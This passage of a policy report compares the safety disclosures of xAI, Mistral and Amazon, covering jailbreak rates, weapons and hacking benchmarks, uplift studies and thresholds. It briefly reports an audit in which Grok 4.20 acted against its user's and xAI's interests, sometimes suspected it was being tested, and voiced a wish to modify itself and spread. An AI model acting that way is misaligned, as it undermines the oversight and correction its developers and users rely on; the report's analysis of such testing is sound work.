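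The newest cards report other measures of the safeguards, most of them reassuring. Under xAI's standard set of jailbreaks, Grok 4.6 gave forbidden help in 0.04% of cases, down from 0.73% for Grok 4.5. But on StrongREJECT, a public set of jailbreaks, the rate rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. Grok 4.6 refused all the dangerous biology and chemistry requests in xAI's private sets and complied with 6.9% of the harmful or ambiguous requests in an internal hacking test.

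### Longer cards with fewer kinds of risk

The Grok 4.20 card is eight pages long and almost entirely about safety. The Grok 4.6 card is 41 pages long, with 21 pages on coding, office work, engineering, AI research and online search, and six on hacking, biology and chemistry. Its stated purpose is to describe the model's capabilities and "indicate where this model is most useful". It therefore serves partly as marketing, although the safety pages contain more biology and hacking tests than before. These tests include CVE-Bench, in which the model attacks flaws in realistic web applications. Without safeguards, Grok 4.6 scored 39.8% and Grok 4.5 scored 35.2%.

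The Grok 4.20 card, by contrast, covers all four of the Code's compulsory risks. One of its headings is "Harmful Manipulation", the Code's own term, which appears neither in California's definition of catastrophic risk nor in xAI's framework of the time. This is the earliest clear trace of the Code in xAI's safety documents, almost three months before the company adopted the same vocabulary in its framework. The test under the heading is MakeMeSay, which xAI had used since the first card under the label "persuasion".

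xAI then added harmful manipulation to its framework on 30 June 2026 and dropped the test two weeks later. The Grok 4.5 and 4.6 cards contain no test of manipulation at all. They do measure sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's wrong answer, but that concerns a model that gives in to people and not one that influences them. MakeMeSay was a crude test, as xAI acknowledged when it played down the model's poor score, so its removal would matter little if the company had put something better in its place.

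xAI has cut more from its disclosures on loss of control. For Grok 4.20, it ran an automated audit, in which one AI system builds elaborate scenarios to tempt another into misbehaving. The audit found that the model acted against its user's interests in 14% of the relevant scenarios and against xAI's in 4%, both lower than for Grok 4. In one scenario, the model had evidence that its operator meant to flood a village. In 9% of cases, the model said that it might be in a test, and xAI warned that it might sometimes suspect this without saying so. When xAI asked what the model would do without any duties or constraints, it expressed a wish to modify itself, spread and explore the universe.

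These results are hard to interpret, because a model that sabotages a plan to flood a village may be behaving well. But they are relevant to whether people can direct and correct the model, which honesty and sycophancy scores barely measure. The two newer cards include no comparable audit.

The cards do have a new section on "R&D enablement", which is relevant to loss of control, although xAI presents it purely as a strength. xAI asked an early version of Grok 4.6 to make xAI's chat service run faster. In five hours, the model tried 297 possible improvements and proposed seven changes, three of which xAI now uses. On an internal test of similar work, xAI scored Grok 4.6 at 61.1% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 52.1%. OpenAI treats this kind of ability as a potential danger. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) checks OpenAI's models against a threshold for AI self-improvement and concludes that none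 of them reaches it. xAI has published the data for a similar assessment but has not made the assessment itself.

### Whether Grok 4.6 is below xAI's thresholds

SpaceXAI makes one explicit claim about thresholds in the Grok 4.6 card, that the model scores "below the FAIF safety thresholds on dual-use knowledge". It takes this to mean that the model would be of limited help to someone who already has training. (FAIF is xAI's framework, and dual-use knowledge is useful for both legitimate research and weapons.) In the Grok 4.5 card, SpaceXAI called that model "sub-threshold" without citing any framework.

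xAI writes in the Grok 4.6 card that its framework "defines the capability thresholds", but the public text of that framework, dated 30 June 2026, does not contain any. Only the February 2025 draft gave numbers for these tests, and Grok 4.6 scores far above them, with 67.4% on VCT against an example limit of 15%, and 90.0% on WMDP's biology questions against 65%. The comparison is not quite fair to xAI, since those limits were only examples and probably assumed working safeguards, but no published number supports xAI's claim.

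The claim could still be true if xAI has unpublished thresholds. xAI describes VCT as a "safety-threshold evaluation". If the threshold is a score on that test, it must be higher than 67.4% for the claim to hold, which is more than three times the average score of expert virologists. Such a high threshold would need a good explanation. If the threshold is something else, such as a combination of tests or a judgement by staff, the VCT score does not show that the model is below it.

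xAI's language has also become calmer as the scores have risen. In the first card, xAI called Grok 4's "expert-level biology capabilities" its area of highest concern and said that they significantly exceeded those of human experts. By July 2026 it described a model with a higher VCT score as having "solid but sub-threshold" knowledge. The company may have learned in the meantime that such scores predict less real-world danger than it had feared. It has not presented any evidence of this, and the claim about people with training leaves out beginners, who might gain more from the model's help.

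OpenAI reached a different conclusion about a model that seems broadly similar. It treats GPT-5.6 Sol as having High capability in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk, and has added corresponding safeguards. In xAI's own comparison, Sol scores 83.6% on CyberGym and Grok 4.6 scores 79.7%. LatchBio, a company that publishes biology benchmarks, found that Grok 4.6 performs comparably to Sol in several areas of biology. These areas are mostly ordinary research, so the result does not prove that the two models are equally dangerous. The companies may have classified the models differently because their thresholds differ, not because the models do. Only OpenAI has said publicly which side of its threshold it places its model on, and that this led it to add safeguards.

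### Unnamed outside testers

xAI has used outside testers since the first card, but it has not named those who examined the most dangerous abilities. In the Grok 4 card, as in the framework of the same date, it cited outside tests of hacking ability. For Grok 4.20, outsiders tested an early version's refusals and audited it for deception and scheming. xAI did not say who they were or what they found.

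For Grok 4.6, xAI gave unnamed evaluators a version without restrictions, the kind of access the Code calls for. xAI says they "corroborated" its own results on hacking. A developer that tested alone could not report this, but xAI does not say which tests the evaluators ran, what scores they got or whether they had any reservations. The evaluators have not published a report under their own names that provides these details.

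The anonymity is odd because xAI thanks 14 organisations at the end of the card and states beside many results who ran the test. It names who assessed Grok's spreadsheets, legal work and mechanical drawings, but not who tested its ability to break into computers. One partner, Scale AI, did work on a safety test. It measured how reliably the model refuses questions about radiological and nuclear weapons, and found that the model refused correctly in 97.9% of cases.

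On 1 September, 20 days after Grok 4.6 became available, SpaceXAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) cited independent tests by LatchBio in which the model was the best at refusing disguised hazardous requests while still completing routine biology. This result is again about safeguards.

### The six tests applied to the cards

In the table, the six tests of a substantive capability report apply only to results on dangerous capabilities. So a named partner for a coding benchmark doesn't count as an outside tester, and the old limit on dishonesty doesn't count as a threshold.

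| Card | Named method | Numerical result | Pre-mitigation testing | Published threshold | Identified outside testers | Publication by release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Grok 4 Fast | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Probably |
| Grok 4.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Grok 4.20 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Probably not |
| Grok 4.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
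| Grok 4.6 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Only for refusals | Yes |

Every card meets the criterion that deserves the most weight, pre-mitigation testing. xAI met it in August 2025, before any of the state laws applied, and has continued to meet it through two changes of framework. The Code may have prompted the first card, but neither SB 53 nor the start of EU enforcement has led to lasting improvement on the other criteria. Grok 4.1 had a card on release day, before SB 53 took effect, but two models released after the law took effect apparently lacked one at launch.

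xAI could pass the remaining tests without running a single new evaluation, by publishing a threshold for VCT and the names of its cyber evaluators.

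## Mistral: a signature and few published safety results

Mistral has released several models since it signed the Code, but it does not appear to have published a safety framework, a summary of a Model Report or a score on any test of dangerous capabilities. It may not be required to give any of these to the AI Office or the public, because the Code's safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk, and it is unclear whether any Mistral model qualifies.

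Web searches turn up no such documents, but Mistral's trust centre, its help centre or the downloadable technical documentation for its Large 3 model could contain safety results that search engines don't show. The absence of published results is least certain for Mistral Large 4, which came out as a preview on 6 October 2026.

### Medium 3, before the signature

The most detailed outside account of Mistral's disclosures is the *Mistral Transparency Report*, which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models published in December 2025. It covers Medium 3, a model Mistral released on 7 May 2025, two months before the Commission published the Code. The report gives Mistral 18 points out of a possible 100, with one point available for each indicator.

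Mistral gets none of the nine points for evaluating risks and safeguards, and none for risk thresholds. Stanford CRFM found no list of the risks Mistral had considered, no results from risk tests and no outside evaluators. It also found no comparison of the model's behaviour before and after Mistral added safeguards. Such a comparison would come close to showing what a pre-mitigation result would.

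At launch, Mistral published 14 benchmark scores for the model, including 92.1% on HumanEval, a coding test, and 57.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It also had outsiders compare the model's answers with those of competing models. If Mistral tested whether the model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, it did not publish the results.

Mistral instead described tools for its customers. It sells access to a moderation service that flags nine categories of harmful text, such as hate and illegal activities, and it offers a "safe mode" that adds cautious instructions to a user's prompt. It also promised to stress-test its models for their ability to produce child sexual abuse material. These measures address real harms, but they do not show how much the model could help someone build a weapon.

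Mistral got three of its 18 points because its terms of service ban "vulnerability, penetration, or similar testing" of its products. Stanford CRFM reads the ban as disclosing that Mistral has no reward scheme for finding flaws, no process for reporting them and no legal protection for researchers who look for them, and it gives a point for each disclosure. If one of Mistral's models falls under the Code's safety chapter, Mistral would have to make an exception to these terms, because the chapter requires free access for independent evaluators and forbids retaliation against them.

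Since Medium 3 came out before the Code, these scores are a baseline. They can't show whether the signature changed anything.

### What Mistral has published since

Mistral released Medium 3.1 on 12 August 2025, less than two weeks after the Commission named the company as a signatory. Its more important release, Large 3, followed on 2 December. Mistral said it had trained the model from scratch on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. It released the weights under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. It put technical documentation for customers on its AI Governance Hub, a section of its legal website.

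The hub has a page for each family of models. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3.0* consists of the documentation archive and a table of release dates and classifications. *Mistral Medium 3.0* has a similar table, ending with Medium 3.5, released on 29 April 2026. Neither page contains anything about severe risks or safety tests.

The archive may be thorough on other subjects, but if Mistral followed the Commission's documentation form, it need not contain any dangerous capability results.

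Developers also report safety tests in model cards and research papers. Mistral AI's card for the downloadable weights, *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, recommends the model for uses including enterprise assistants and "scientific workloads". The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open such models are, found no research paper, training code or information about training data for Large 3.

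Mistral has since become more open about training data. Its help centre used to tell customers, "We do not communicate on our training datasets", and explained that the company kept the datasets and its training methods proprietary. The AI Act nevertheless requires a public summary of training content. A week after Mistral launched Large 3 and the smaller models alongside it, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) complained that no meaningful summary had appeared for them.

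The summaries came the following summer. According to AI Accountability Lab's *Ministral 3 3B* (2026), Mistral last updated its summary for that model, one of the smaller models in the family, on 31 July 2026, eight months after the model's release and two days before the Commission gained the power to enforce the rule. Mistral AI's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Ministral 3 8B, another model in the family, is marked as version 1 and dated 31 July 2025. The year is probably a misprint for 2026, since Mistral did not release the model until December 2025.

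Mistral disclosed something it had previously refused to discuss, apparently once a law required it and a regulator was about to enforce that law. The Act is a more likely cause than the Code, which Mistral had signed a year earlier. No European law requires Mistral to publish dangerous capability results, and it seems to have made no similar disclosure about them. Mistral gives no reason for this on its model pages.

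### The Seoul commitment

More than a year before it signed the Code, Mistral promised to publish a safety framework. Stanford CRFM lists it among the developers that agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Under these commitments, each developer would publish a policy on how it evaluates and manages severe risks.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts sixteen companies that agreed in Seoul and four that joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a policy, including Amazon and xAI but not Mistral. METR has not revised its list since, and searches turn up no later framework from Mistral.

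If twenty companies made the commitment and only twelve had published a policy, at least eight, including Mistral, had not kept it. The twelve include Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, so a shortage of staff is not a very convincing excuse for a company of Mistral's size.

The Seoul commitment is stricter about publication than the Code, which lets a signatory decide that a public summary is unnecessary. If Mistral has sent the AI Office a framework, it may have complied with the Code without meeting its Seoul commitment.

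### Do Mistral's models have systemic risk?

Mistral does not seem to consider its Large 3 or Medium 3 models to have systemic risk. On its governance hub, it classifies every version of both, including Medium 3.5, as a "General Purpose AI Model". If it considered one of them to have systemic risk, it would probably say so there. The label is not conclusive, however, because models with systemic risk are also general-purpose models.

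Outside descriptions do little to show whether any Mistral model is in the systemic-risk class. CSET names GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as models in that class. It does not name a Mistral model, but its list contains only examples and is older than Large 3.

The main test is whether training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Mistral did not disclose the training compute for Medium 3, and no published estimate for Large 3 is readily available. A rough calculation is possible for Large 3 because Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025) gives the model's size. It has 675 billion parameters but is a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network, in this case 41 billion parameters, to process each token (a word or part of a word).

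Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. Large 3 has 41 billion active parameters, so training it took about 246 billion operations per token. The total depends on how many tokens Mistral trained on, which it has not said.

| Training tokens (assumed) | Estimated training compute | Share of the 10^25 threshold |
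|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 25% |
| 20 trillion | 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 49% |
| 30 trillion | 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 74% |
| 41 trillion | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP | About 100% |

The nearest published figure is for a different model, Ministral 3 8B, which Mistral says it trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text. Large 3 would need about four times that minimum to reach the threshold, which is a large but not impossible amount. Reinforcement learning and other later training would add to the total.

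The hardware gives a second estimate. An H200 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, and large training runs might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, 3,000 chips would perform about 10^23 operations a day and reach the threshold in roughly 100 days. Faster 8-bit arithmetic could reduce that to about 50 days. Mistral has not said how long the training took, and three months would not be unusual.

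These estimates suggest that Large 3 is probably below the threshold, though not by a wide margin. It is almost certainly not a frontier model under California's SB 53, which sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. To reach that, Mistral would have needed to train on about 400 trillion tokens, or for more than two and a half years on the same chips at 16-bit precision.

Large 4 is more likely to cross the European threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. If Mistral trained Large 3 on at least 10 trillion tokens, a successor with four times the compute would reach it. Mistral gives neither the size nor the training compute of Medium 3.5 on the model's legal page, so any estimate of its compute would be a guess.

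A company whose model reaches the threshold must notify the Commission. Neither legal page mentions a notification, though a company would not necessarily announce one there.

### What Mistral owes in each case

If Large 3 has no systemic risk, its open-source licence exempts Mistral from both of the AI Act's documentation duties, leaving only the copyright policy and the training summary. The documentation on Mistral's hub would then go beyond what the Act requires, and the Code may be part of the reason Mistral published it. The exemption would not cover Medium 3, whose weights Mistral did not release.

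Mistral would not have to produce the safety chapter's framework and Model Report either, unless it chose to apply the chapter anyway. The European Commission allows this and expects a company that does so to specify which models the chapter will cover. Mistral does not appear to have published such a list.

If Large 3 or Large 4 has systemic risk, the open-source exemption does not apply, and Mistral must give the AI Office a framework and a Model Report. Both documents could already exist without the public knowing.

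Mistral would also have to judge whether a public summary is "necessary". There is a strong case that one is for a model with downloadable weights. When companies run Large 3 on their own computers, Mistral does not monitor how people use it, so the companies have to manage the risks themselves, and they can't do that well without knowing the model's capabilities.

Mistral's silence is therefore not evidence that it has broken the Code. It may have had nothing to report or may have reported in private, and only Mistral and the AI Office know which.

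### Testing by outsiders

Open weights partly make up for the missing results, because anyone with suitable hardware can test the model. Mistral has also released the base version of Large 3, which it had not yet trained to follow instructions. Models usually learn to refuse harmful requests during that training, so outsiders can study Large 3 largely without safeguards.

Relying on outsiders has drawbacks, though, because they can start only after release and running a model with 675 billion parameters is expensive. Mistral is deprecating Large 3 on 31 October 2026 in favour of Large 4, but that does not affect the copies people already have.

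Mistral's safety results could matter even if its models are less capable than the leading American ones, as they may well be. By February 2025, according to xAI's draft framework, the best language models already scored higher than expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Mistral Large 3, released ten months later, would not have to be among the world's best models to do the same. Mistral could show whether it does by publishing the model's score on that test.

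### The six tests

"None found" in the table covers Large 3, Medium 3.5 and Large 4, and is most provisional for Large 4.

| Test | Dangerous capability evidence | Closest thing Mistral has disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Named method | None found | General benchmarks, such as coding and science tests for Medium 3 |
| Numerical result | None found | Scores on those benchmarks |
| Pre-mitigation testing | None found | Base weights for Large 3, which others can test |
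| Published threshold | None found | Nothing comparable |
| Identified outside testers | None found | Outside comparisons of Medium 3's general quality |
| Publication by release | None found | General benchmark scores on launch day for Medium 3 |

Mistral does worse than xAI on every test that xAI's model cards pass, even though xAI refused to sign two of the Code's three chapters. Mistral is also the best available example of what the Code achieves without help from American law. So far, the Code has not led Mistral to publish any capability evidence, though this is a fair test of the safety chapter only if at least one Mistral model has systemic risk.

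## Amazon: capability reports that began before the Code

Amazon has published dangerous capability evaluation results for two of its Nova models. The first report, on Nova Premier, Amazon's most capable model at the time, came out three days before the Code. The second, on Nova 2.0 Lite, came out in January 2026, after Amazon had signed the Code and SB 53 had taken effect, but it closely resembles the first in structure and wording. Amazon published its most detailed results in a July 2026 research paper, without naming the model.

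| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Amazon agrees to the Seoul safety commitments |
| February 2025 | Amazon publishes its Frontier Model Safety Framework |
| April 2025 | Amazon releases Nova Premier |
| 7 July 2025 | Report on Nova Premier |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code |
| 1 August 2025 | The Commission names Amazon as a signatory |
| 31 October 2025 | Amazon's submission to the OECD |
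| December 2025 | Amazon announces the Nova 2 models |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
| 27 January 2026 | Report on Nova 2.0 Lite |
| July 2026 | Research paper on weapons uplift |

### The framework of February 2025

Amazon published its framework at the AI summit in Paris. In the introduction, Amazon describes it as consistent with the commitments it had endorsed in Seoul. The framework sets three "critical capability thresholds", and Amazon promises not to release a model that reaches one of them without appropriate safeguards:

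- **Weapons:** the model gives expert-level, interactive instruction that would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. The help must go materially beyond what public research and tools offer.
- **Cyber offence:** the model gives a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, enough extra help to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation.
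- **Automated AI research:** the model can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks.

These descriptions are more specific than anything in xAI's current framework, but none includes a score. The third threshold is also so high that a model could do nearly all of a laboratory's research, with a few people still involved, and arguably remain below it.

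Amazon commits to testing each model in two rounds before release. It first runs a "maximal capability evaluation" to find the limits of what the model can do, then a "safeguards evaluation" to check whether the protections are adequate. Amazon also promises to publish "information about" its safety evaluations in connection with each frontier launch, which could mean anything from a single paragraph to a full set of scores.

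Amazon does not appear to have published a revised version of its February 2025 framework, which its researchers still cited in July 2026. The framework mentions neither the Code nor SB 53, because both came later. Amazon had promised to revisit the framework at least once a year, though a review need not lead to changes.

The old text would fit neither the Code nor SB 53 well. It does not cover harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four compulsory risks, and it has no separate threshold for loss of control. It also does not explain how Amazon manages the risks of using its own models internally, which SB 53 requires large frontier developers to cover. Amazon could have given the AI Office a fuller framework in confidence, but if SB 53 applies to Amazon, the company needs to publish a compliant one.

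### Biology and chemistry benchmarks

*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026), written by Amazon employees, reports tests in all three of the framework's domains. It compares Nova 2.0 Lite, a relatively cheap model that can reason before it answers, with Nova 1.0 Pro and Nova Premier. The earlier report is *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025).

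The table gives the scores from the January 2026 report.

| Test | Nova 1.0 Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| ProtocolQA | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| BioLP-bench | 11% | 23% | 24% |
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | 15% | 30% | 29% |
| Cybench, unguided | 2.5% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Cybench, guided through smaller steps | 7.5% | 7.5% | 15% |

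For the biology and chemistry tests, the researchers ran Nova 2.0 Lite at three levels of reasoning and reported the best result. This is good practice for finding out how capable a model is.

Nova Premier and Nova 2.0 Lite both outscored expert virologists, who average 22.1% on VCT. Krishna and colleagues mention the experts' average when they introduce the test, but then compare Nova 2.0 Lite only with earlier Nova models. The 2025 report had no VCT score, so the public did not learn that Nova Premier had beaten the experts until more than six months after Amazon declared the model safe.

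The Nova models are still much weaker than xAI's on these tests. Grok 4.1, released shortly before Nova 2.0 Lite, scored 61% on VCT's text-only questions and 37% on BioLP-bench. The comparison is rough because Amazon may have used a different version of VCT.

The main uncertainty is whether Amazon switched off the safeguards. Its framework calls for tests of maximal capability, but Krishna and colleagues do not state which safeguards were active during the benchmarks. The model could still refuse in at least one test, in which Amazon showed it structural images of 105 chemicals, some of them dangerous. Amazon measured how accurately it answered safe questions and how often it refused dangerous ones. The refusal rate, which reflects safeguards, was higher for Nova 2.0 Lite than for Nova Premier.

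### The weapons study

To go beyond benchmarks, Amazon hired Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, to assess both models.

The Nova Premier study was small, with 120 prompts that Nemesys chose on synthetic biology, microbiology and delivery systems. Three experts scored each answer in a blind review. Nova Premier refused 17% of the prompts and partly deflected another 18%. It directly answered the remaining 78 prompts (65%), including 44 that experts had marked "Definitely Should Not Respond". The experts rated the direct answers 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness.

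Nemesys concluded that Nova Premier routinely showed a capability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological weapons. Krishna and colleagues published this uncomfortable finding with the numbers. They called the study exploratory and promised more rigorous ones for later models.

Nemesys's study of Nova 2.0 Lite was far larger, with nearly 800 participants, but Amazon's January report gives no scores from it. The report says the model stayed below the "overall" CBRN threshold but gave people meaningful help with the scientific and technical parts of planning a radiological attack. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring. For chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, the report says the result confirmed that Amazon's existing safety systems worked.

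That last inference is hard to follow. The study could show how much the model was able to help only if the safeguards were off, and could confirm that they worked only if they were on.

### What the July 2026 paper adds

The missing numbers are probably in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026), by researchers from Amazon and Nemesys. The paper describes a study of a "pre-release frontier model" with the same radiological finding, but it counts 527 participants, while the January figure was nearly 800. The January figure may include reviewers or people whose plans the team discarded. The model in the paper could instead be Nova 2 Pro, which Nemesys also assessed.

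In most domains, the participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had no degree in the subject. Each wrote a plan for an attack in a fixed scenario. One group had only ordinary internet access, and a second had the model from the start. A third planned without the model on the first day and revised the same plan with its help the next day. The researchers could therefore measure both whether the model helped people write a plan and whether it helped them improve one they already had. Experts scored every plan four to six times without knowing whether the model had contributed.

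The researchers defined "material uplift" from the model as a statistically significant increase in at least one score, by 10% or more of the scale, for both new and revised plans. They also asked how often the model's instruction reached expert level and compared the plans' estimated chance of success with the record of real plots.

| Type of weapon | Material uplift | Instruction rated expert-level or better (limit: 10%) | Estimated chance of delivery | Limit based on past cases |
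|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% | 55% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% | 26% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% | 7% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% | 17% |

Most of Amazon's published benchmark scores concern biology, but biology showed the least uplift. None of the benchmarks in the January report is specifically about radiological weapons. A company relying only on the usual tests would probably have missed the problem.

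The radiological result also has weaknesses. The limit of 7% comes from only 42 past plots, three of which led to the use of a weapon. Gupta and colleagues mark the domain as meeting their rule, which requires significant uplift for both new and revised plans, but their discussion reports it only for new ones. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the chances of success are experts' estimates.

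Even so, the paper casts doubt on the January report's conclusion. The researchers treat uplift as established when a model exceeds all their criteria at once, and this model did so in the radiological domain. Under Amazon's framework, a model crosses the threshold if it would enable a non-expert to produce and deploy "a CBRN weapon". A radiological weapon is enough, because the framework has no "overall" threshold that averages the four types of weapon. By Amazon's own later criteria, the model seems to have crossed the threshold in one domain before Amazon added safeguards.

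A reasonable reply is that a model crosses the framework's threshold only if it helps people "reliably", and an estimated 23% chance of delivery is not reliable in the ordinary sense. The framework also allows the release of a model that crosses the threshold if the safeguards are adequate. Gupta and colleagues report that Amazon retrained the model to address the problem, updated its content moderation and repeated the test, and that the model no longer exceeded the limits. They give no scores from the retest. The January report mentioned the filters and monitoring, but not the retraining or the retest.

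### Hacking

The January report understates Nova 2.0 Lite's improvement on Cybench by calling it a 7.5% uplift, when the score rose by 7.5 percentage points. Of the 40 challenges, Nova 2.0 Lite solved four without guidance and six with guidance, compared with one and three for Nova Premier. These scores are still low (Grok 4.1 solved 39%), and most of the improvement came on the easiest challenges.

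The model also scored above 85% on two sets of cybersecurity questions. The researchers then examined individual Cybench attempts and found that it was fairly good at analysing weaknesses but often failed to turn the analysis into a working attack.

The paper tends to treat these failures as signs of safety. In one challenge, the model gave the size of a piece of data as four bytes instead of eight, and the paper says this "avoided completing" the final step. This mistake is not a safeguard, because a better model would not make it. The paper also concludes that the model's abilities "naturally align" with education and defence, but the evidence mostly shows that the model was not yet good enough at attacking.

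Krishna and colleagues made similar claims about Nova Premier, but safeguards clearly affected that result, because content filters stopped the model in one challenge before it could produce an exploit. Nova Premier's low score may therefore partly reflect its filters, and some of Nova 2.0 Lite's improvement could come from different test conditions, but neither report gives enough detail to tell.

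Amazon's experts also tested Nova 2.0 Lite by hand on Hack The Box, a platform with realistic practice networks. The model first worked alone, then with extra information where it had failed, and finally as an assistant to a human tester. Amazon separately tested whether the model could write malware that evades modern defences. Amazon concludes that the model did not cross the threshold and gives one figure, a "marginal improvement (within 10% of human baseline)" in cloud security. It does not say how many challenges or testers were involved and gives no results for the malware tests.

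They also describe the threshold in two ways. The section begins with what a non-expert could do with the model's help but ends with a "moderately skilled" person, as in the framework. The difference matters because a model needs to be much more capable to turn a beginner into a dangerous hacker than to help someone who already has training. No outside organisation appears to have reviewed the hacking results for either model.

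### AI research and METR's review

For the third threshold, Amazon used RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning tasks. Krishna and colleagues describe three attempts by Nova 2.0 Lite but give no scores. When asked to repair a damaged language model, it copied in data of the wrong dimensions and failed. In another task, it found by trial and error a valid way to speed up a training process. In the last, it designed a series of models but overlooked the need to train one. These results support the conclusion that such a system could not replace an AI laboratory's researchers.

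METR agreed, and the report includes its full statement. METR based its view mainly on transcripts and benchmark scores supplied by Amazon, along with information that helped rule out a severe failure to draw out the model's abilities. METR reviewed Amazon's evidence rather than testing the model independently, but the review is still valuable because readers can see what METR concluded and why.

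METR had been more involved with Nova Premier. It rescored the model's work on six RE-Bench tasks and found that every solution either failed or fell well short of the reference. It also examined simulations in which several copies of the model worked together or competed. METR noted that Amazon's filters were active in these trials and recommended repeating some of them with the safeguards disabled. Amazon does not say in the newer report whether it did so.

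The newer report also omits the results of those simulations. With Nova Premier, automated judges had flagged behaviour for review in 56% of the scenarios, compared with 33% for Nova 1.0 Pro. Amazon reviewed the flagged behaviour and decided that none of it crossed a threshold. Krishna and colleagues still list "multi-agent stress tests" among their methods for Nova 2.0 Lite but report no findings from them.

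### "Safe for public release"

In 2025, Amazon declared Nova Premier safe to release and tied that verdict to the promises it had made at the Paris summit. In 2026, it declared Nova 2.0 Lite safe for public release under its own framework. The 2026 report mentions the summit in its introduction rather than in the verdict. Neither report mentions the Code or SB 53.

Both reports also state, in almost the same words, that external reviewers "concur" that the model is safe for public release with its current safeguards. But METR's statement on Nova 2.0 Lite covers only the threshold for automated AI research and does not address weapons, hacking or the safeguards. Amazon summarises Nemesys's conclusion but does not quote it.

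The final paragraph of the newer report goes further and claims that the model "does not enable material uplift for weaponization", although the same report describes meaningful uplift in the radiological domain a few pages earlier. The claim may refer to the model after Amazon strengthened its safeguards, and the later paper supports that reading if it concerns the same model. In January, however, readers had no retest results to support it.

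Amazon's evidence supports its verdict on AI research well. Its verdict on hacking is plausible, given the low Cybench scores, but relies on manual tests that outsiders can't assess. Its verdict on weapons depended on a study whose numbers Amazon had not yet published.

The Code's influence on these reports is hard to identify. After signing, Amazon improved its testing with a much larger weapons study and a harder virology test, but it had promised more rigorous studies on 7 July 2025, before the Commission published the Code. Amazon also became less open in some respects. The newer report has no figures from Nemesys and no simulation results. The Code regulates testing in detail, and it may have affected the quality of Amazon's tests more than it affected what the company published.

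SB 53 did not require the January report either, because Amazon had released Nova 2.0 Lite before the law took effect.

### Other Nova models

Amazon's December 2025 technical report, *Amazon Nova 2*, introduces four models. Nova 2 Lite (the "Nova 2.0 Lite" of the safety report) is the economical one, and Nova 2 Pro is the most capable. Nova 2 Omni can generate images as well as text, and Nova 2 Sonic is for spoken conversation. Amazon says it evaluated Lite, Pro and Omni under its framework, and that it tested Lite and Pro in the most detail and used outside assessors for both. It names the benchmarks and concludes that the models are below all three thresholds, but it gives no scores for dangerous capabilities. It also says its assessments of weapons risk were still under way.

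| Model | Dangerous capability results |
|---|---|
| Nova 1.0 Pro | Scores published for comparison in both safety reports |
| Nova Premier | Own report, July 2025 |
| Nova 2 Lite | Own report, January 2026 |
| Nova 2 Pro | Conclusions only, December 2025 |
| Nova 2 Omni | Conclusions only, December 2025 |
| Nova 2 Sonic | Not among the models Amazon lists as tested under its framework |

The most important gap is Nova 2 Pro. No separate safety report on Pro or Omni is readily available. Pro is better than Lite at software engineering, scoring 70.0% against 64.5% on SWE-bench Verified with Amazon's own tools, so it may also be better at hacking. In January, Amazon promised to publish reports on other Nova models as they became generally available, so it may not yet have to publish one for a model that only some customers can use. It also said that its results for Nova 2.0 Lite were "indicative"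 for Nova Act, a product for building software agents that runs on a customised version of Lite.

Neither safety report gives the computing power used in training, so they don't show whether a Nova model exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP or California's 10^26. Amazon claims that Nova 2 Pro matches or exceeds Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on a broad range of benchmarks, and the Code's drafters, in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, name Gemini 2.5 Pro as an example of a model with systemic risk. It is plausible that Nova 2 Pro is also such a model, but the benchmarks are weak evidence because companies can reach similar scores with quite different amounts of computing power.

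Amazon used many other outside firms to test the Nova 2 models' safeguards. One was Chatterbox Labs, whose software sends adversarial prompts to a model. Amazon says the software runs on the developer's own infrastructure, which lets an outside firm test unfinished models without receiving a copy.

### The submission to the OECD

Amazon's other major disclosure from this period, its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), contains almost no test results. It is Amazon's response to a voluntary OECD questionnaire on AI safety that grew out of the G7's Hiroshima process. The report appeared three months after the Commission named Amazon as a signatory of the Code.

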